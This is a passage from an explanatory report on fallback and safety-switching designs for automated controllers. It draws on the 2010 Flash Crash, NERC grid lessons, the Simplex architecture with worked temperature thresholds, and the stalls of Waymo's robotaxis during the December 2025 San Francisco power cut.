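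The fund's program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If volume doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 contracts a minute because the same contracts keep changing hands, such a program raises its sales from 9,000 to 18,000 a minute even though there are no new buyers. The crash counts as an adaptive case because the fund's program responded to live volume by a fixed rule, although the accounts do not explain how the high-frequency traders' programs worked.

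E-mini prices fell another 1.7% in the 15 seconds before 14:45:28, when the Chicago exchange CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of the two market regulators, CME's software pauses trading if the latest price would trigger a series of stop-loss orders and push the price outside a range of six points either way. Stop-loss orders sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Prices rebounded after the pause.

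It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. CME Group stated in written testimony that futures stopped falling when the pause began, while share prices kept falling steeply. CME had an interest in defending its system, but the comparison is useful because the two markets had moved almost together until then. Buyers might have returned at those prices without a pause. The same software had stopped E-mini trading several times during the 2008 financial crisis, and comparing what happened after each pause would give better evidence than this pause alone.

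If the pause worked, it also did so without anyone finding or removing the cause. The fund's program kept selling until 14:51, when the market was already rising.

Automatic stops at individual firms, by contrast, made some share prices fall further. As prices fell, many firms' trading systems shut down while staff checked whether the prices were real. Each shutdown protected the firm, but together they removed so many buyers that some shares traded for a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from their 14:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Regulators and exchanges then introduced five-minute halts for individual shares that applied across US markets.

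Grid companies could have a similar problem if a cold morning made all their learned controllers switch to backups at once. A backup plan that relies on buying power from neighbours would fail if every neighbour had the same plan.

### Instructions that operators could not block

In April 2017 NERC published lesson LL20170401, about a grid operator whose dispatch software received incomplete data and sent bad instructions to power plants. Operators recognised the problem and blocked some instructions but could not block or override others. Generation fell, and the area control error and the grid's frequency deviated for almost 20 minutes. This is a comparison case because the dispatch software was an optimiser rather than a machine learning system.

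The operators had noticed the fault and decided what to do, but they had no way to carry out the decision for some instructions. Training them to react faster would not have helped with those. The disturbance lasted 20 minutes, and NERC's summary does not include how long the operators took to notice it.

*Lessons Learned Summary* (Hackman, 2017), a set of NERC slides, lists corrections that included automatic blocks on instructions that exceeded certain criteria and better ways for operators to intervene. The company also gave staff extra manual controls to use until the software was ready. The slides recommend testing both kinds of control periodically under various conditions. Variety matters because a test with an instruction that operators could block would have missed the ones they couldn't.

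### The Simplex design

The Simplex design includes a fallback controller. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, credits the design to Sha (2001). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the equipment, and a simple controller can take over to keep it safe. A monitor switches between them using a rule that engineers have to design for each system.

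*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of such designs, describes an approach in which most of the verification effort goes into the simple controller, the monitor and the switching logic. This is attractive for learned controllers because engineers have to prove that the simple controller can take over in time, not that a neural network will always behave well.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines when a monitor must switch to a simple controller. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. The monitor must switch while the state is still recoverable, so it leaves a margin for how far the state could move before the next check.

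Suppose a server room must not exceed 80°F (27°C). It can warm by at most 0.5°F a minute, and the backup cooling takes four minutes to stop a rise. The backup can therefore save the room from any temperature up to 78°F. If the monitor checks every five minutes, the room could warm by another 2.5°F between checks, so the monitor has to switch above

80 − 0.5 × (4 + 5) = 75.5°F.

This is the time condition again, with the nine minutes converted into degrees.

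A wide margin is safer but takes the learned controller out of service more often. Engineers can fix the safe region in advance for the worst conditions or calculate it during operation from current conditions. The second method allows a narrower margin but needs computing time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two methods by doing most of the calculation in advance. The remaining calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average. The time condition depends on the worst case, which was 4.13 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds between the controller's actions.

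### A fallback that is out of date

The rule depends on the engineers knowing how well the fallback works. If the backup cooling has worn and now needs ten minutes to stop a rise, the room could be at 75.5°F at one check, 78°F at the next, and 83°F before the backup takes effect, even though the monitor switched when it was supposed to.

A learned controller can make such a change harder to notice. A controller that engineers keep retraining may compensate for a weakening chiller for months, while the backup keeps the settings that suited the plant three years ago. Knight's Power Peg code had also gone years without use or testing while the software around it changed, though it was never meant as a fallback.

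*SL1-Simplex* (2020), a design for self-driving cars, adapts to changing conditions by letting its backup safety controller switch between a stored model of the car and one learned while driving. This helps keep the backup up to date, but the backup then relies on a learned model, which needs its own checks. For a cooling plant, running on the old rules one day a week, as suggested in the section on monitors, would be a simpler way to test the fallback.

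The main controller and its backup can also share a fault, as the two redundant control centres did in December 2019. To reduce this risk, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends that the two use different algorithms or sensors. In the server room, one thermometer stuck at 74°F would give the learned controller, the backup and the monitor the same wrong reading. During Winter Storm Elliott, ERCOT's backup forecasts came from other suppliers' software but were also too low.

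Simplex is most useful when a danger can be defined by a limit on something measurable, such as temperature or voltage. It would not have detected the drop in the cooling controller's savings from 10% to 2%, because the plant stayed within every limit. A day-ahead demand forecast has no physical state to monitor until the next day, so the decision to abandon it has to be based on other evidence.

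### Switching back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that, in the original Simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. They added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it after an unsafe action. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows a return once the system is safe and stable.

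Switching back needs a stricter threshold than switching to the backup. If the server room's cooling switched to the backup controller above 75.5°F and back as soon as the room cooled to 75.5°F, the two controllers could keep alternating. Requiring an hour below 72°F before switching back would prevent that. In 2016, NERC published a related lesson about a control system whose settings made it switch to backup servers several times, in a loop that hindered the recovery.

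Engineers need to find the cause before they retrain the model. Retraining makes sense if the model caused the problem, but if the cause was a stuck sensor, retraining on its readings would add a second fault.

Shadow running then tests the repaired model on live data, but only in the conditions that occur during the test. Engineers should also replay the conditions that caused the failure, such as ERCOT's holiday. Shadow running also can't show how equipment would respond to the model's instructions, so a building owner could return one chiller to learned control for a week, with the old rules ready to take over, before returning the others.

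### When people are the fallback

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The incident is relevant because the taxis' fallback was to ask a person, but it is a boundary case because the taxis use the roads without controlling the signals, and the accounts do not trace the stoppages to a component fitted to data.

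A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power cut, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars had coped early in the power cut and that requests increasingly overloaded the remote staff by evening.

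A queue can grow this suddenly even if staff work at a steady pace. Suppose 20 people each answer one request a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute, and after an hour 600 cars are waiting. The last car will wait half an hour, blocking other traffic. The arrangement could have passed every test in a small power cut, and Waymo describes it as effective in smaller ones.

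*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a web page from the county transport agency (SFCTA), reports that over 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites company data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The total is probably better described as stoppages than as taxis, since one car can stop several times.

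People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff waited 53 minutes on one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

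Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 successful crossings support that view. But how often a car requests help is part of its software design, and Waymo responded partly by changing the software to give cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

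That change should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check from some crossings. Judging whether it is worthwhile requires knowing how often remote staff had told a car to wait. Waymo also declined to tell supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car. Without that ratio, the city can't work out how large a power cut the system could handle.

A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some taxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Remote help that treats each car separately would not find that order.

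Infrastructure companies could make the same mistake. Having an engineer retime a junction by hand may work when one controller fails. But if a bad update affects 200 junctions, four engineers who each take an hour per junction will need 50 hours. Signals that return to a timetable automatically don't have this problem.

### How the fallbacks compared

| Sector | Fallback | Result | Useful test beforehand |
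|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Timetable, historical counts or constant requests for green | Traffic kept moving, sometimes with long delays | Disconnect detectors in a simulation and measure the delay |
| Demand forecasts | ERCOT's backup models | Ready in time but also too low; reserves covered the gap | Run the backup on past cold days |
| Grid control | Previous model and manual instructions after the faulty update; manual blocking in LL20170401 | The first restored control; the second worked only in part | Try to block every type of instruction on a training system |
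| Trading | No working fallback at Knight; an exchange pause in May 2010 | Knight's rollback increased the damage; prices recovered after the pause | Roll back on a test system that receives current orders |
| Building cooling | Hand-written local rules | Took over when limits conflicted; performance not reported separately | Run the rules one day a week |
| Driverless taxis | Remote staff | Coped at first, then fell behind | Simulate requests from every car in a district at once |

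The cases differ too much to rank the sectors, but the simple automatic fallbacks generally did better than the improvised ones. The cooling plants' rules also ran on alternate days throughout the trials, so the staff knew they worked. Knight's staff had to invent a response while the router was trading.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes that operators validate fallbacks through drills and simulation before deployment. Its fallback for traffic is a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle, and its fallback for buildings enforces limits on comfort and air quality. Neither needs a person to approve each action. A drill should still time detection, decision and switching separately, preferably on a night shift, and compare the total with the time available before harm occurs. It should also establish who can order a stop without calling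 a manager.

Testing a fallback can itself cause a failure. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery, and one trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. NERC describes a grid company that lost remote monitoring and control for 51 minutes while testing new login software at its backup control centre. Anyone who tests a fallback should therefore check, before the market opens or the next shift begins, that the main system is back on live data.
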